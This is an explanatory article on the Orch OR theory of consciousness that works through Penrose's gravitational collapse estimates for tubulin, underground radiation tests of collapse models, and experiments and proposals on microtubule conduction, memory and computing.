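Orch OR requires a superposition in microtubules to displace enough mass, even if it is perfectly isolated. Penrose's rule, τ ≈ ħ/E_G, determines how much, and Hameroff and Penrose calculate that a superposition of 20 billion tubulin dimers would collapse in 25 milliseconds. They assume that every atomic nucleus has a sharply defined position. In real solids, the position of a nucleus is about two thousand times less sharply defined than they assume, so the whole brain may not contain enough tubulin.

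### Two gravitational fields at once

In general relativity, mass curves space and time. A mass in two places at once would produce two slightly different curvatures, which would be in superposition along with the mass. Penrose thinks this superposition is unstable. The Schrödinger equation needs one time that applies to the whole state. Two differently curved spacetimes don't provide one, because nothing fixes which place and moment in the first corresponds to a given place and moment in the second. Mureika's *Implications for cognitive quantum computation and decoherence limits* describes the conflict in terms of falling. Each alternative would have its own path of free fall, but Einstein's theory requires everything at one place to fall the same way.

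Penrose treats the mismatch as an uncertainty in the energy of the superposition, E_G. In quantum mechanics, a state with an uncertain energy doesn't last. A radioactive nucleus whose energy is uncertain by E survives for about ħ/E on average, and Penrose applies the same rule to the superposition. Diósi had already reached the same formula by starting from a limit on how precisely anyone could measure a gravitational field (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026, *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*).

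This is a reason to suspect that gravity causes collapse, but it isn't proof. Most physicists who work on quantum gravity expect gravity to obey quantum rules, in which case two curvatures could stay in superposition for as long as nothing disturbed them. There is no generally accepted theory of quantum gravity, so only experiments can settle the question.

The exact definition of E_G, as Curceanu and colleagues write it, is

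E_G = (G/2) ∫∫ δρ(r) δρ(r′) / |r − r′| d³r d³r′,

where G is the gravitational constant and δρ is the density of mass in one alternative minus the density in the other. Wherever the two alternatives agree, δρ is zero and adds nothing. Some physicists multiply the whole expression by 8π, or about 25, which makes every collapse 25 times faster. The 2014 calculation for tubulin leaves this factor out, and so do the sums below unless they mention it.

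The rule gives much shorter times for large objects than for small ones. Mureika calculates that a proton or neutron in two places 10⁻¹⁵ metres apart would stay that way for about 10¹⁵ seconds, or tens of millions of years. A milligram speck of dust in two places a hundredth of a millimetre apart would collapse in less than 10⁻¹⁶ seconds.

A collapse in 25 milliseconds corresponds to an E_G of about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules, roughly a trillionth of kT, the energy of random thermal motion at body temperature. Hameroff and Penrose point out that E_G is an uncertainty that sets a time limit, not energy that pushes anything, so it doesn't have to exceed thermal or chemical energies to have an effect. Heat matters because it causes decoherence before the time limit is up.

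### The sum for tubulin

The estimate takes four steps.

1. A collapse in 25 milliseconds needs E_G = ħ/τ = (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴)/0.025, or about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules.
2. A carbon nucleus has a mass m of 2 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms and a radius a of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres. If it moves by about its own width, it contributes roughly Gm²/a, or 10⁻⁴⁷ joules.
3. A tubulin dimer has the mass of about 9,200 carbon atoms, so it contributes about 10⁻⁴³ joules.
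4. Dividing the first figure by the third gives about 4 × 10¹⁰ dimers.

Hameroff and Penrose get 2 × 10¹⁰, and the two results agree, given how rough the calculation is. They considered counting the displaced mass as whole proteins with their mass smoothed out, as separate nuclei, or as separate protons and neutrons. They expect the nuclei to contribute most.

The nuclei in a protein are tens of thousands of times further apart than the distance they move, so each one contributes separately to the gravitational self-energy, and the total grows in proportion to the number of dimers. If 2 × 10¹⁰ dimers collapse in 25 milliseconds, a collapse that takes half a second needs a twentieth as many, or about a billion. In faster versions of the theory, a collapse in 10⁻⁷ seconds needs 5 × 10¹⁵, near the 10¹⁵ that Ma and Wang use.

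Collapse in 10⁻⁸ seconds would require 5 × 10¹⁶ tubulin dimers. Hameroff and Penrose think a billion neurons, about 1 per cent of the brain, would be enough. At 10⁹ dimers per neuron, about 5 per cent of the dimers in those neurons would have to take part. For the slow version they assumed 0.1 per cent. With that share, the fast version would need 50 billion neurons, about half the brain.

All these calculations also assume that Newton's law of gravity holds at distances of 10⁻¹⁵ metres, where nobody has been able to test it. Mureika calculates the effect of extra dimensions of space, curled up too tightly for us to notice, which would make gravity stronger at short distances. With six such dimensions about 10⁻¹⁴ metres in size, some ten thousand dimers would collapse in 25 milliseconds. Almost any cell with microtubules would then have enough dimers for a conscious moment, which Mureika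 finds hard to believe.

### How sharply a nucleus is located

The second step treats the nucleus as a small, hard ball with an exact position, but the wave function of a nucleus in a molecule spreads over a region much larger than the nucleus itself. Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues write in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (2021) that in Penrose's proposal the mass spreads with the wave function. Some spread is essential, because if the mass sat at a single point, E_G would be infinite and every superposition would collapse at once.

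Take a ball of mass m and radius R and shift it by a distance d. Leaving out factors close to 1, the formula for E_G simplifies in two cases:

- if d is much larger than R, E_G ≈ Gm²/R
- if d is much smaller than R, E_G ≈ Gm²d²/(2R³)

Hameroff and Penrose use the first case, with R equal to the radius of the nucleus. If each nucleus were instead smeared over a radius of 5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, about that of a hydrogen atom, and still moved by only 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, the shift would be one twenty-thousandth of the radius. The two positions would overlap almost completely, so δρ would be close to zero nearly everywhere.

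The second case then applies, and a carbon nucleus contributes about 7 × 10⁻⁶¹ joules, 16 trillion times less than before. A dimer contributes 6 × 10⁻⁵⁷ joules. A collapse in 25 milliseconds now needs about 7 × 10²³ dimers, which weigh around 130 kilograms. A brain with 10¹¹ neurons and 10⁹ dimers in each has 10²⁰ dimers, or about 18 grams of tubulin.

The smearing length R matters so much because each nucleus's contribution is inversely proportional to R cubed, so doubling R cuts that contribution to an eighth. No other quantity in the calculation is both as influential and as uncertain. Hameroff and Penrose acknowledge that R is highly uncertain, and they relate this uncertainty to how "crystalline" microtubules are.

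The nuclei in a crystal would be too spread out, though. Donadi and colleagues calculated from X-ray scattering that the nuclei in a germanium crystal at the temperature of liquid nitrogen have a spread of 5 × 10⁻¹² metres. Carbon nuclei are lighter, so they tend to spread more. Even at absolute zero, a nucleus of mass m that vibrates at angular frequency ω has a spread of √(ħ/2mω). For a carbon nucleus that vibrates 30 trillion times a second, as it might in a stiff chemical bond, this is about 4 × 10⁻¹² metres.

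With that spread, Orch OR requires about 3.5 × 10²⁰ dimers, more than three times the number in a brain. The extra factor of 8π would reduce this to 1.4 × 10¹⁹, still a seventh of all the tubulin in the brain and 700 million times the published figure. This problem is serious for the theory's main worked example and doesn't depend on any experiment that looks for collapse.

### The search for radiation

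Penrose gives an average time for collapse but no equation for what happens to the particles. Diósi supplied one. In his model, collapse constantly gives every particle tiny random kicks. Electrically charged particles radiate when accelerated, so ordinary matter should emit faint X-rays and gamma rays. The kicks and the radiation are stronger when the mass density is more sharply concentrated.

Physicists call the smearing length in this model R₀. Donadi and colleagues calculate that if R₀ were 10⁻¹⁵ metres, about the size of a nucleus, a gas would warm by about 10⁻⁴ degrees a second, or nearly 9 degrees a day. Gases don't warm like this, though the warming could be smaller if particles had some way to lose the energy again. Radiation is a better test because the kicks that cause it would continue even if the temperature stayed level.

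Donadi and colleagues looked for it in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, under 1,400 metres of rock that stops nearly all cosmic rays. Their detector was a germanium cylinder 8 centimetres wide and 8 centimetres long, inside layers of copper and lead. They chose gamma rays with wavelengths longer than a nucleus but shorter than an atom. At these wavelengths, the 32 protons in a germanium nucleus radiate in step, so their signal is about a thousand (32²) times as strong as one proton's, and the electrons are too far away to cancel it.

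In 62 days they counted 576 gamma rays in the chosen range. Known radioactivity in the equipment accounted for 506, and they didn't consider the difference good evidence of collapse. In their analysis, the number of gamma rays from collapse should be

(1.8 × 10⁻²⁹ m³)/R₀³.

If R₀, the length over which the mass is smeared, equals the spread of nuclei in germanium, 5 × 10⁻¹² metres, as Penrose's approach implies, collapse would have added about 144,000 gamma rays. Donadi and colleagues concluded with 95 per cent probability that R₀ is above 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, a value at which collapse would have added only about 114. The combination of Diósi's equation with Penrose's way of smearing the mass is therefore clearly wrong.

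Two later experiments raised the limit. In 2022 the Majorana Demonstrator, another underground germanium detector, put R₀ above about 8.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, after a correction and a conversion to Diósi's version of the formula. According to Curceanu and colleagues, XENONnT, a dark-matter detector filled with liquid xenon, has now raised the limit to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, which is wider than an atom.

#### What the limit means for Orch OR

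In 2022 Derakhshani, Diósi, Curceanu and two other physicists applied the Gran Sasso limit to microtubules. They found that if nuclei move by about their own width, a collapse in 25 milliseconds needs 4 × 10²³ dimers. McQueen converted this to 4 × 10¹⁷ neurons, about four million times as many as a person has, in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?* (2023).

Physics World's *Quantum theory of consciousness put in doubt by underground experiment* (2022) also reports that 10¹² dimers would be enough if whole proteins were in two places at once, about 3 nm apart. The smearing length hardly matters here, because the proteins move much further than the nuclei are smeared. If a thousandth of the dimers in each neuron take part, a million neurons could supply that many.

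But this version needs the large movements of tubulin that Hameroff and Penrose abandoned. It also makes decoherence much faster, because two positions nanometres apart affect the surrounding water and ions in clearly different ways. The article gives the mass in superposition as 10⁻¹⁶ kilograms, but 10¹² dimers have a mass of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ kilograms, which is about two million times larger and makes the task that much harder.

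Derakhshani and colleagues called Orch OR "highly implausible" when based on the simplest collapse model. They left open whether a more sophisticated model, such as one that conserves energy, might suit it better.

### Whether Penrose's version escapes

Defenders of Orch OR reply that Diósi's model predicts the radiation but Penrose's does not. McQueen agrees that the experiments refute one variant of the theory but says nobody advocated that variant. Critics had already pointed out in 1990 that Diósi's model, with R₀ the size of a nucleus, predicted radiation that people would have noticed. Gassab and colleagues also still consider Penrose's version plausible.

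The physicists behind the search now largely accept this. In 2021 they wrote that Penrose's proposal "in the present formulation, is ruled out". Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi and others from the original team, now say that the experiment did not test the formula τ ≈ ħ/E_G on its own. They add that even a model like Diósi's could survive if its random kicks were weaker at high frequencies, because the detectors recorded only X-rays and gamma rays. Anyone who proposes such a model has to say how much weaker the kicks are, so that other experiments can test it.

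The 2021 team made its stronger claim because it had derived Diósi's equation by assuming only that collapse happens at random with a fixed average lifetime, like radioactive decay. Hameroff and Penrose also compare collapse to radioactive decay, as do Wiest and Puniani. Donadi and colleagues add that Penrose used the assumption explicitly in a 2019 paper with Richard Howl and Ivette Fuentes. Donadi and another member of the team, Angelo Bassi, have also argued that any model in which collapse is a real physical process should predict radiation, according to Quanta Magazine's *Experiments Spell Doom for Decades-Old Explanation of Quantum Weirdness*.

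According to McQueen, Penrose avoids the radiation by proposing that collapse also acts on the past. In most models, collapse suddenly confines a particle that had been spread out, which gives it a kick. In Penrose's proposal, once collapse has happened, the particle has always been in roughly one place, so it was never suddenly confined and received no kick.

Nobody has yet expressed this idea in exact mathematics, which Derakhshani and colleagues consider a weakness. McQueen answers that the precise models get their precision from concepts that also lead to unwanted radiation and conflict with relativity, so it is reasonable to wait for better ones. That is a fair defence of continuing the research. But the radiation searches neither rule out nor support Penrose's version, because it makes no prediction about radiation.

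The reply also does not address the earlier problem, because E_G depends on how far the nuclei are smeared, whether or not collapse produces radiation. The table shows how many dimers would have to collapse together in 25 milliseconds if their nuclei move by 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres. A brain has about 10²⁰ dimers, or 10¹⁹ by Ma and Wang's count.

| Smearing length | Source of the figure | Dimers needed | Their mass |
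|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ m | Radius of a carbon nucleus, as Hameroff and Penrose assume | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 8 billionths of a gram |
| 4 × 10⁻¹² m | Carbon in a stiff bond at absolute zero | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 65 grams |
| 5 × 10⁻¹² m | Cold germanium crystal | 7 × 10²⁰ | 130 grams |
| 5 × 10⁻¹¹ m | About the Gran Sasso limit | 7 × 10²³ | 130 kilograms |
| 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ m | XENONnT limit | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 tonnes |

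In the last row the smeared nuclei overlap, so the estimate treats each dimer as a smooth ball. The second row applies to Penrose's own version, and the last two apply only if Diósi's model or something close to it is right. A defender of the published figure would have to explain why E_G should depend on the size of the nucleus rather than on the spread of its wave function. Larger movements would reduce the number of dimers needed, but not by enough. Collapse would still need about 6 × 10¹³ dimers if the nuclei moved somewhat further than their own spread, and 10¹² even if whole proteins were in two places 3 nm apart.

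### The same formula applied to machines

Many quantum computers use superconducting circuits, in which electrons travel in pairs called Cooper pairs. In one kind of qubit, the two states differ in which side of a thin barrier a single pair is on. A Cooper pair has a mass of 1.8 × 10⁻³⁰ kilograms. If it is in a superposition of two places 100 nm apart, E_G is about Gm²/d, or 2 × 10⁻⁶³ joules, and the superposition lasts 5 × 10²⁸ seconds, about a hundred billion times the age of the universe. If a million pairs moved together, E_G would be a trillion times larger, and the superposition would still last more than a billion years.

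This counts only the electrons, but some nuclei in the metal will also shift slightly in response, as they do in tubulin according to Orch OR. Even if a million aluminium nuclei moved by their own width and had perfectly sharp positions, collapse would take about a month, while real qubits of this kind typically lose coherence within milliseconds. A superconducting quantum computer is therefore very far from Penrose's threshold until someone measures it.

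The sodium clusters in the Vienna experiment come closer, because each has a mass of about 2.8 × 10⁻²² kilograms and its wave covered gaps 133 nm apart. A cluster is only 8 nm wide, so the two positions are completely separate. E_G is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴⁵ joules and the predicted lifetime is about 2,000 years, although it would be about 13 years if the nuclei were perfectly sharp. The clusters stayed coherent for only 10 milliseconds, so the experiment doesn't test Penrose's rule. To collapse in 10 milliseconds, a cluster would need about 50 million times the mass. It would then be 3 micrometres wide, and its two positions would have to be further apart than its width.

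Vibrating crystals have plenty of mass but hardly move. The 16-microgram sapphire crystal in the 2023 experiment was in a superposition of positions about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres apart. If its nuclei are smeared over 5 × 10⁻¹² metres, the superposition's predicted lifetime is about 5,000 years. If they are perfectly sharp, it is about half a minute. The actual superposition lasted far less than a millisecond.

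Donadi and colleagues mention another experiment, which used vibrations in diamond to put an estimated 10¹⁶ carbon atoms into a superposition of positions 10⁻¹¹ metres apart. This separation is larger than the width over which each nucleus is smeared, so the first of the two simplified formulas roughly applies, and the predicted lifetime is only about three seconds. The vibrations died away in about 10⁻¹² seconds, too soon to test that prediction.

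Once the nuclei move further than their own spread, moving them further does little to speed up collapse, so a builder would need more or heavier nuclei to do that. If someone could put the 16-microgram crystal into a superposition of positions 2 × 10⁻¹¹ metres apart, ten million times the distance achieved so far, it should collapse in about 14 milliseconds. That speck of material would meet Orch OR's mass requirement, whereas meeting it with tubulin that moves as the theory describes would take several brains' worth.

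### Experiments that could decide

A direct test has to put a large enough mass in two places, protect it from its surroundings for longer than ħ/E_G, and then check whether the two alternatives can still interfere. Penrose, William Marshall, Christoph Simon and Dirk Bouwmeester proposed one in 2003, in which a single photon would push a tiny mirror into a superposition. For a mirror of about 10⁻¹² kilograms, Donadi and colleagues calculate a collapse time of 2 to 13 milliseconds. Without the factor of 8π they include, the collapse time would be about 0.05 to 0.3 seconds. Curceanu and colleagues say that shielding the mirror, especially from thermal noise, is still very difficult.

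Hameroff and Penrose suggest putting a crystal cube 10 micrometres wide in a superposition of positions about the diameter of a nucleus apart. They expect it to collapse after seconds or perhaps minutes. The cube has about the same mass as 20 billion tubulin dimers, a few times 10⁻¹² kilograms, and the distance is about the same too. Yet in the same review they estimate that the dimers would collapse in 25 milliseconds. If the cube's nuclei were not smeared at all, it would collapse in a similarly short time, so the longer estimate seems to allow for some smearing that the tubulin estimate leaves out. If the nuclei were smeared as much as those in germanium, collapse would take several years.

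If a solid object's superposition survived for a minute, a defender of the theory could therefore say that the nuclei were more smeared out than expected. Experimenters can avoid this problem by moving the object much further than any plausible smearing length, or by using a gas.

In a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms share one quantum state, each atom's wave function covers the whole cloud, so the smearing length is the cloud's measurable size. About four billion caesium atoms in a ball with a radius of 1 micrometre should collapse in roughly two seconds once the ball's two superposed positions are well apart. Such a ball would be millions of times denser than ordinary condensates. A looser cloud with a radius of a tenth of a millimetre would need ten times as many atoms to collapse in the same time.

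The atoms would also have to be in a joint superposition of all being on the left and all being on the right. When physicists split a condensate in the usual way, each atom is separately in both places, and E_G is smaller by a factor of about the number of atoms. Experiments have put individual rubidium atoms in superpositions half a metre wide, but single atoms are much too light. Nobody has come close to putting billions of atoms in a joint superposition.

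Decoherence also ends superpositions, and it also acts faster when the object is larger or the separation is greater. To tell the two apart, experimenters could vary the temperature and the pressure of the remaining gas. Decoherence should slow as they lower both, while collapse under Penrose's rule would set a fixed limit on how long the superposition lasts. They could then change the mass and check whether that limit shifts as E_G predicts.

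If a well-measured condensate stayed in superposition for many times ħ/E_G, Penrose's rule would be wrong, regardless of any equation later added to it, and Orch OR would lose its mechanism. If the condensate collapsed after about ħ/E_G, physicists would have found a new effect of gravity. The number of dimers a brain needs would then be much easier to calculate, and the published figure of 20 billion would probably prove far too low.

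## Building the device from tubulin

Hameroff and Penrose estimate that a conscious moment takes 20 billion tubulin dimers, which together weigh about 4 billionths of a gram. A 2.5-microlitre droplet of laboratory tubulin solution holds more than a thousand times as many. If atomic nuclei are as spread out as in a stiff chemical bond, the device would need about 26 litres of the same solution, which would be very expensive but possible. It is harder to establish what microtubules do outside a cell, and whether any of it is the process the theories describe.

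### Growing and wiring the tubes

Suppliers purify tubulin from the brains of pigs or cows and sell it as a powder. It assembles into microtubules in a warm solution containing GTP and magnesium. In *Microtubules as Sub-Cellular Memristors*, Tuszynski, Friesen and colleagues (2020) kept the solution at 37 °C for 30 minutes while the tubulin dimers assembled by themselves. Microtubules grown this way are unstable once their GTP has split, so the team added paclitaxel to stabilise them.

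The chip was a piece of glass with five parallel platinum wires, each 4 micrometres wide and 6 micrometres from the next. The researchers let the solution flow across the wires, and tubes settled wherever they landed. Under a fluorescence microscope, the four gaps seemed to have 2, 3, 10 and 7 tubes bridging them. For some measurements, the team sent a current between two outer wires and read the voltage on the two wires in between. This reduces errors from poor contact between wire and protein.

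The salt in the buffer, the solution that keeps the acidity steady, also conducts electricity. The team diluted the buffer to a twentieth of its usual strength so that the salt wouldn't hide the effect of the tubes.

### How well microtubules conduct

Conductivity measures how easily a material carries current. It is about 5 siemens per metre (S/m) for seawater and about 60 million for copper.

A microtubule has a strong negative charge, which attracts positive ions from the solution. Tuszynski and colleagues think these ions carry most of the current as they move along the tube's surface. They cite an experiment in which researchers watched single tubes turn in an alternating electric field. The motion implied a conductivity of about 0.15 S/m, 15 times that of the solution. About half of tubulin's negative charge is on flexible tails that stick out from the wall. When the researchers cut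 off the tails with an enzyme, the tubes lost 40 per cent of their charge, and their conductivity fell by 40 per cent, to 0.09 S/m.

Santelices and colleagues found that microtubules raised the conductance of a dilute solution by 23 per cent at 100 kilohertz, while the same amount of loose tubulin lowered it by 5 per cent. From this, Tuszynski and colleagues estimated that a single tube has a conductivity of about 20 siemens per metre. Kalra and colleagues found that microtubules also store charge, because the positive ions outside and the negative protein form two layers of charge. They estimated a capacitance of 3 picofarads (trillionths of a farad) for a tube 20 micrometres long. These are classical effects of the kind one would expect from any highly charged thread in salty water.

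Bandyopadhyay's group has reported much more unusual results. Using four contacts on a microtubule, the group measured conductivities of 0.1 to 100 S/m with a steady current, but 1,000 to 100,000 S/m at certain frequencies. It interpreted this as ballistic conduction, in which charges pass through a material without scattering. In *Atomic water channel controlling remarkable properties of a single brain microtubule* (2013), the group also compared single tubulin proteins with single microtubules, with and without the water inside the tube, and found the same energy levels in one protein as in a tube of 40,000 dimers. It attributes the high conductivity to the water in the core, an explanation that Tuszynski and colleagues describe as claimed but not proven.

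Other laboratories' results agree only in part. An experiment with tubes in tiny channels gave an upper limit of 90 S/m for their conductivity, and the estimate of 20 S/m also falls within the group's range for a steady current. Santelices and colleagues found a conductance peak near 110 kilohertz, just above the lowest of the group's three frequency bands. But they measured many tubes in solution and found a conductivity far below the group's peaks. None of these experiments repeated the original measurement on a single tube with the same kind of contacts and the same frequencies.

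Even a successful repeat wouldn't show that the effect was quantum. A radio tuner also passes one frequency much better than its neighbours.

### Memory in a microtubule

*Multi-level memory-switching properties of a single brain microtubule* (Sahu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2013), a paper from Bandyopadhyay's group, describes a single microtubule as a memory switch similar to those in flash memory. The researchers could set the current through it to different levels between 1 picoampere and 1 nanoampere, and could distinguish levels 2 picoamperes apart. That gives about 500 levels, and the group says the tube can store about 500 "distinct bits". But if a tube can be at only one level at a time, 500 levels amount to about 9 bits, because 2⁹ is 512.

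Two other teams have found electrical switching or memory in larger samples. Cantero, Perez and colleagues (*Two-Dimensional Brain Microtubule Structures Behave as Memristive Devices*, 2019) applied voltage steps to sheets of microtubules from rat brains and found that the movement of charge depended on the voltage. Chiolerio, Draper and colleagues (*On resistance switching and oscillations in tubulin microtubule droplets*, 2019) found that droplets of microtubules stabilised with paclitaxel acted as electrical switches. A short positive pulse made a droplet's resistance oscillate.

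Tuszynski and colleagues think that the memory comes from a property called memristance. A memristor is a resistor whose resistance depends on how much charge has already passed through it. In symbols,

v = M(q) i,

where v is the voltage, i the current and M the resistance after a charge q has passed. It resembles a pipe that widens when water flows one way, narrows when it flows the other way, and keeps its width when the flow stops. If one plots current against voltage while the voltage swings back and forth, a memristor traces a loop that crosses itself at zero. In a microtubule, the tails could do the work of the pipe wall. Passing ions would make them stretch out or fold against the tube, and their position would affect the ions that came next.

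The theoretical loops come from an earlier simulation of ions passing through pores in the microtubule wall, but the simulation itself produced no loops. Tuszynski and colleagues plotted the simulated currents together with a copy that had the signs of current and voltage reversed, then fitted a loop to both. The same procedure would give a similar plot for a diode, which conducts better in one direction than the other but has no memory.

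The team also measured loops in samples with many microtubules, and the loops remained after it subtracted the buffer's contribution. It calls these results preliminary. In full-strength buffer, which is closer to a cell in saltiness, the loops were irregular and noisy, and the team reports "no appreciable difference" between solutions with microtubules and the controls.

Nobody has measured the memristance of a single tube. Tuszynski and colleagues calculate that it is between 1 and 20,000 ohms for a tube 10 micrometres long, but the tube's ordinary resistance is about a billion ohms and would hide the effect. They suggest that memristance matters only when ions wind tightly around the tube, which would need a weak electric field at just the right angle.

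Memristance doesn't require a quantum state either, and it isn't unique to microtubules. Engineers make memristors from titanium dioxide, and Tuszynski and colleagues mention others in silk and plants. *Consciousness and spintronic coherence in microtubules* treats memristance as support for the idea that the microtubule is the brain's basic unit of computation. But ion channels in neuron membranes also behave as memristors, so the same argument would support the conventional view that neurons compute with their membranes.

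### The cavity model

Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos have a quantum proposal for the inside of the tube. Physicists can keep light bouncing between very good mirrors for long enough to exchange energy repeatedly with atoms placed between them. Such a space is called a cavity. Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos, in *QED-Cavity model of microtubules implies dissipationless energy transfer and biological quantum teleportation*, suggest that a microtubule contains something similar:

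1. Water fills the tube's core. Within 1 or 2 nm of the wall, the electric dipoles of the water molecules interact strongly with those of the tubulin, because the force between dipoles increases steeply at short distances. The model assumes that this water is ordered and that the interaction is stronger than the disturbance from heat.
2. The ordered water molecules oscillate together. The energy of this oscillation comes in packets called dipole quanta, which take the place of light in the cavity. Each has an energy of about 4 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV).
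3. Each tubulin dimer takes the place of an atom. It has two states, which differ in the arrangement of its charge, and it exchanges energy with the water. If one dimer does this at a rate λ, N dimers acting together do it at λ√N.
4. The wall is an imperfect mirror, so dipole quanta leak out. The model gives them an average lifetime of 10⁻⁴ seconds.
5. Because of this leakage, the dimers lose their own coherence sooner, after 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ seconds.
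6. The dimers then settle into a soliton, a wave that keeps its shape as it travels. It carries energy along the tube without loss.

The first five steps are calculations or assumptions that nobody has confirmed in a microtubule. The sixth is a solution of equations for a model tube. Mavromatos and colleagues call their ideas "admittedly speculative".

The lifetime in the fourth step is the least plausible number. The oscillation has a frequency of about one terahertz, and ordinary water absorbs waves of that frequency so strongly that they die out within about a picosecond. For the quanta to last 10⁻⁴ seconds, the ordered water would have to absorb about a hundred million times less than ordinary water does. Mavromatos and colleagues point out that the superconducting cavities used in atomic physics hold their energy for a similar time, but those cavities operate close to absolute zero.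 At body temperature, heat alone would put an average of about six quanta into the 4 meV oscillation, unless something shielded it almost completely.

They also cite an experiment in which about 10¹² caesium atoms in two samples at room temperature stayed partly entangled for half a millisecond. That experiment used the atoms' spins, which interact only weakly with their surroundings. The cavity model needs tubulin's dipoles to interact strongly with the water around them, so the comparison offers the model little support.

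The proposed protection is also hard to reconcile with the one in the cavity model, because the same layer of water would need a high dielectric constant for one and a low one for the other. Echternach hopes the water near tubulin has an unusually high dielectric constant, which would shield the tryptophans from stray charges. In the cavity model, a lower dielectric constant strengthens the dipole interactions and makes coherence last longer.

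### A quantum computer made of microtubules

In their 2025 paper *On the potential of microtubules for scalable quantum computation*, the three physicists turned the model into a design for a computer. The design leaves out gravitational collapse, so even a working version wouldn't by itself carry out the process in Orch OR.

The device's unit of information would be a "quDit", which is like a qubit but has more than two states. The physicists use symmetry to reduce a dimer and its six neighbours to four dimers at the corners of a parallelogram. Each dimer has two states, so the four together have 2⁴ = 16, though elsewhere the physicists describe the unit as having four.

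A computation would begin when an outside event, such as an electrical signal, excites one of these units and entangles it with others along the tube. Within a microsecond, the dimers would collapse into a soliton, whose form and route would be the result of the computation. The physicists call this choice of the best path a "decision". They expect the most stable solitons to wind around the tube in a double helix.

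The soliton has to arrive within a microsecond, so to cross an average microtubule, taken to be 25 micrometres long, it would have to travel at 25 metres per second or more. At 2 metres per second, a speed from the earlier model, it would cross one micrometre in half a microsecond but take 12.5 microseconds to travel the whole length. At the newer model's top speed of 155 metres per second, it would travel the whole length in 0.16 microseconds.

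MAPs would connect the tubes and act as logic gates. In the main example, a soliton stands for 1 and no soliton for 0. Two MAPs can each pass a soliton from one tube to another. If only one does, a soliton arrives at the second tube, but if both do, the two solitons arrive out of step and cancel each other. This is an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

As described, the XOR gate is classical. An output of 1 doesn't show which input was 1, whereas a quantum gate must keep enough information to run backwards. XOR gates alone also can't perform every computation, since no combination of them gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. The physicists leave a fuller study of the lattice's computing potential to future work. They also say the scheme depends on being able to prepare the dimers in chosen quantum states.

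They accept an estimate that a dimer stays coherent for 1 to 100 femtoseconds without the cavity, which they consider too short for computing along a whole tube. The cavity therefore has to lengthen this time at least a millionfold.

#### The proposed tests

The physicists suggest two experiments. The first would shine light at different frequencies on microtubules and measure how much they absorb. In a cavity, the atoms' single absorption peak splits into two. When the atoms and the cavity have the same natural frequency ω₀, the peaks are at

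Ω = ω₀ ± λ√N.

Mavromatos and colleagues propose comparing tubes of different sizes to see whether the gap between the peaks grows with √N. Their formulas don't predict this for tubes that differ only in length. A tube four times as long has four times as many dimers, which doubles √N, but also four times the volume, which halves λ, so the gap would stay the same.

A split peak also wouldn't prove that the tube was in a quantum state, because with thousands of dimers, classical optics predicts the same pair of peaks. Similarly, two linked pendulums have two frequencies, where each alone would have one.

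In the second experiment, one photon from each entangled pair would strike a gold film with tiny holes and become a surface plasmon, a wave of electrons along the metal. In 2002, other physicists showed that photons can stay entangled when they are converted into plasmons and back. Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos would cover the film with tubulin, so that the plasmon interacts with the protein before it turns back into light. If the photon were still entangled with its partner, they would take this as a strong hint that the protein had carried the quantum information. They would first have to exclude photons that interacted only with the gold.

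The interaction may also be too weak. The paper gives the energy of a tubulin dimer's interaction with a plasmon's electric field as 0.35 meV, and with the field of a passing nerve impulse as 0.71 meV. Recalculating from the paper's inputs gives ten times as much, 3.5 and 7.1 meV, but even these values are well below the thermal energy at body temperature, 27 meV. The paper says that such fields would need strengthening, for example with nanostructures on the metal.

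Members of the group have fixed tubulin to a gold surface and measured how it bends light. This is a useful first step, but it provides no evidence about coherence. *Using protein microtubules for quantum computations*, a summary from EPJ Plus, which published the 2025 design, leaves the decisive tests to future studies.

The table separates what researchers have measured from what they have calculated or proposed.

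| Claim about microtubules | Basis | Does it need a quantum state? |
|---|---|---|
| They conduct better than dilute salt water | Measured by several laboratories | No |
| They store charge | Measured in solution and converted to a single tube | No |
| They conduct extremely well at certain frequencies | Measured by Bandyopadhyay's group | Not shown |
| A single tube can switch between many current levels, from Sahu and colleagues | Measured | No |
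| A single tube is a memristor, from Tuszynski and colleagues | Calculated, with preliminary measurements on many tubes | No |
| Ordered water keeps dimers coherent for up to a microsecond | Calculated | Yes |
| Groups of dimers work as quDits | Proposed | Yes |

### A microtubule chip that works

Engineers have already built computing chips with moving microtubules, but these chips don't use any of the mechanisms proposed for consciousness. In a cell, the motor protein kinesin walks along microtubules, using ATP as fuel. When engineers fix kinesin to the floor of a narrow channel and supply ATP, it can't walk, so it pushes the microtubules along the channel.

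In 2016, Dan Nicolau and colleagues used this to solve a small puzzle, finding which totals you can make by adding some of the numbers 2, 5 and 9. They etched a network of channels in which the direction a filament took at certain junctions determined whether a number was added to its total. The exit it reached showed the total. There are eight possible totals, from 0 to 16. Many filaments travelled the routes at the same time.

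The arrangement of the channels does the computing, and the filaments move through them like marbles in a maze. The team also ran such a network with actin filaments and a different motor protein, so the method doesn't depend on tubulin's quantum states. Large puzzles are still difficult because each extra number doubles the number of routes, so 30 numbers would give about a billion.

### Obstacles to a larger device

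Cells constantly replace worn-out tubulin, but a chip can do this only if someone supplies fresh protein. Paclitaxel and MAPs make microtubules more stable, but the protein still degrades. Tuszynski and colleagues suggest using this degradation to make biodegradable or self-destructing electronics. That might suit a medical sensor, but a conscious device meant to last for years would need some form of maintenance.

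The tubes also have to stay wet, which exposes them to the ions and water molecules that cause decoherence. The usual remedies are deep cold and a vacuum, but microtubules without a stabilising drug fall apart in the cold, and a vacuum would remove the water that the cavity model relies on. Freezing the tubes might preserve their structure, but it would stop the ion flows and much of the molecular motion that some of the theories require.

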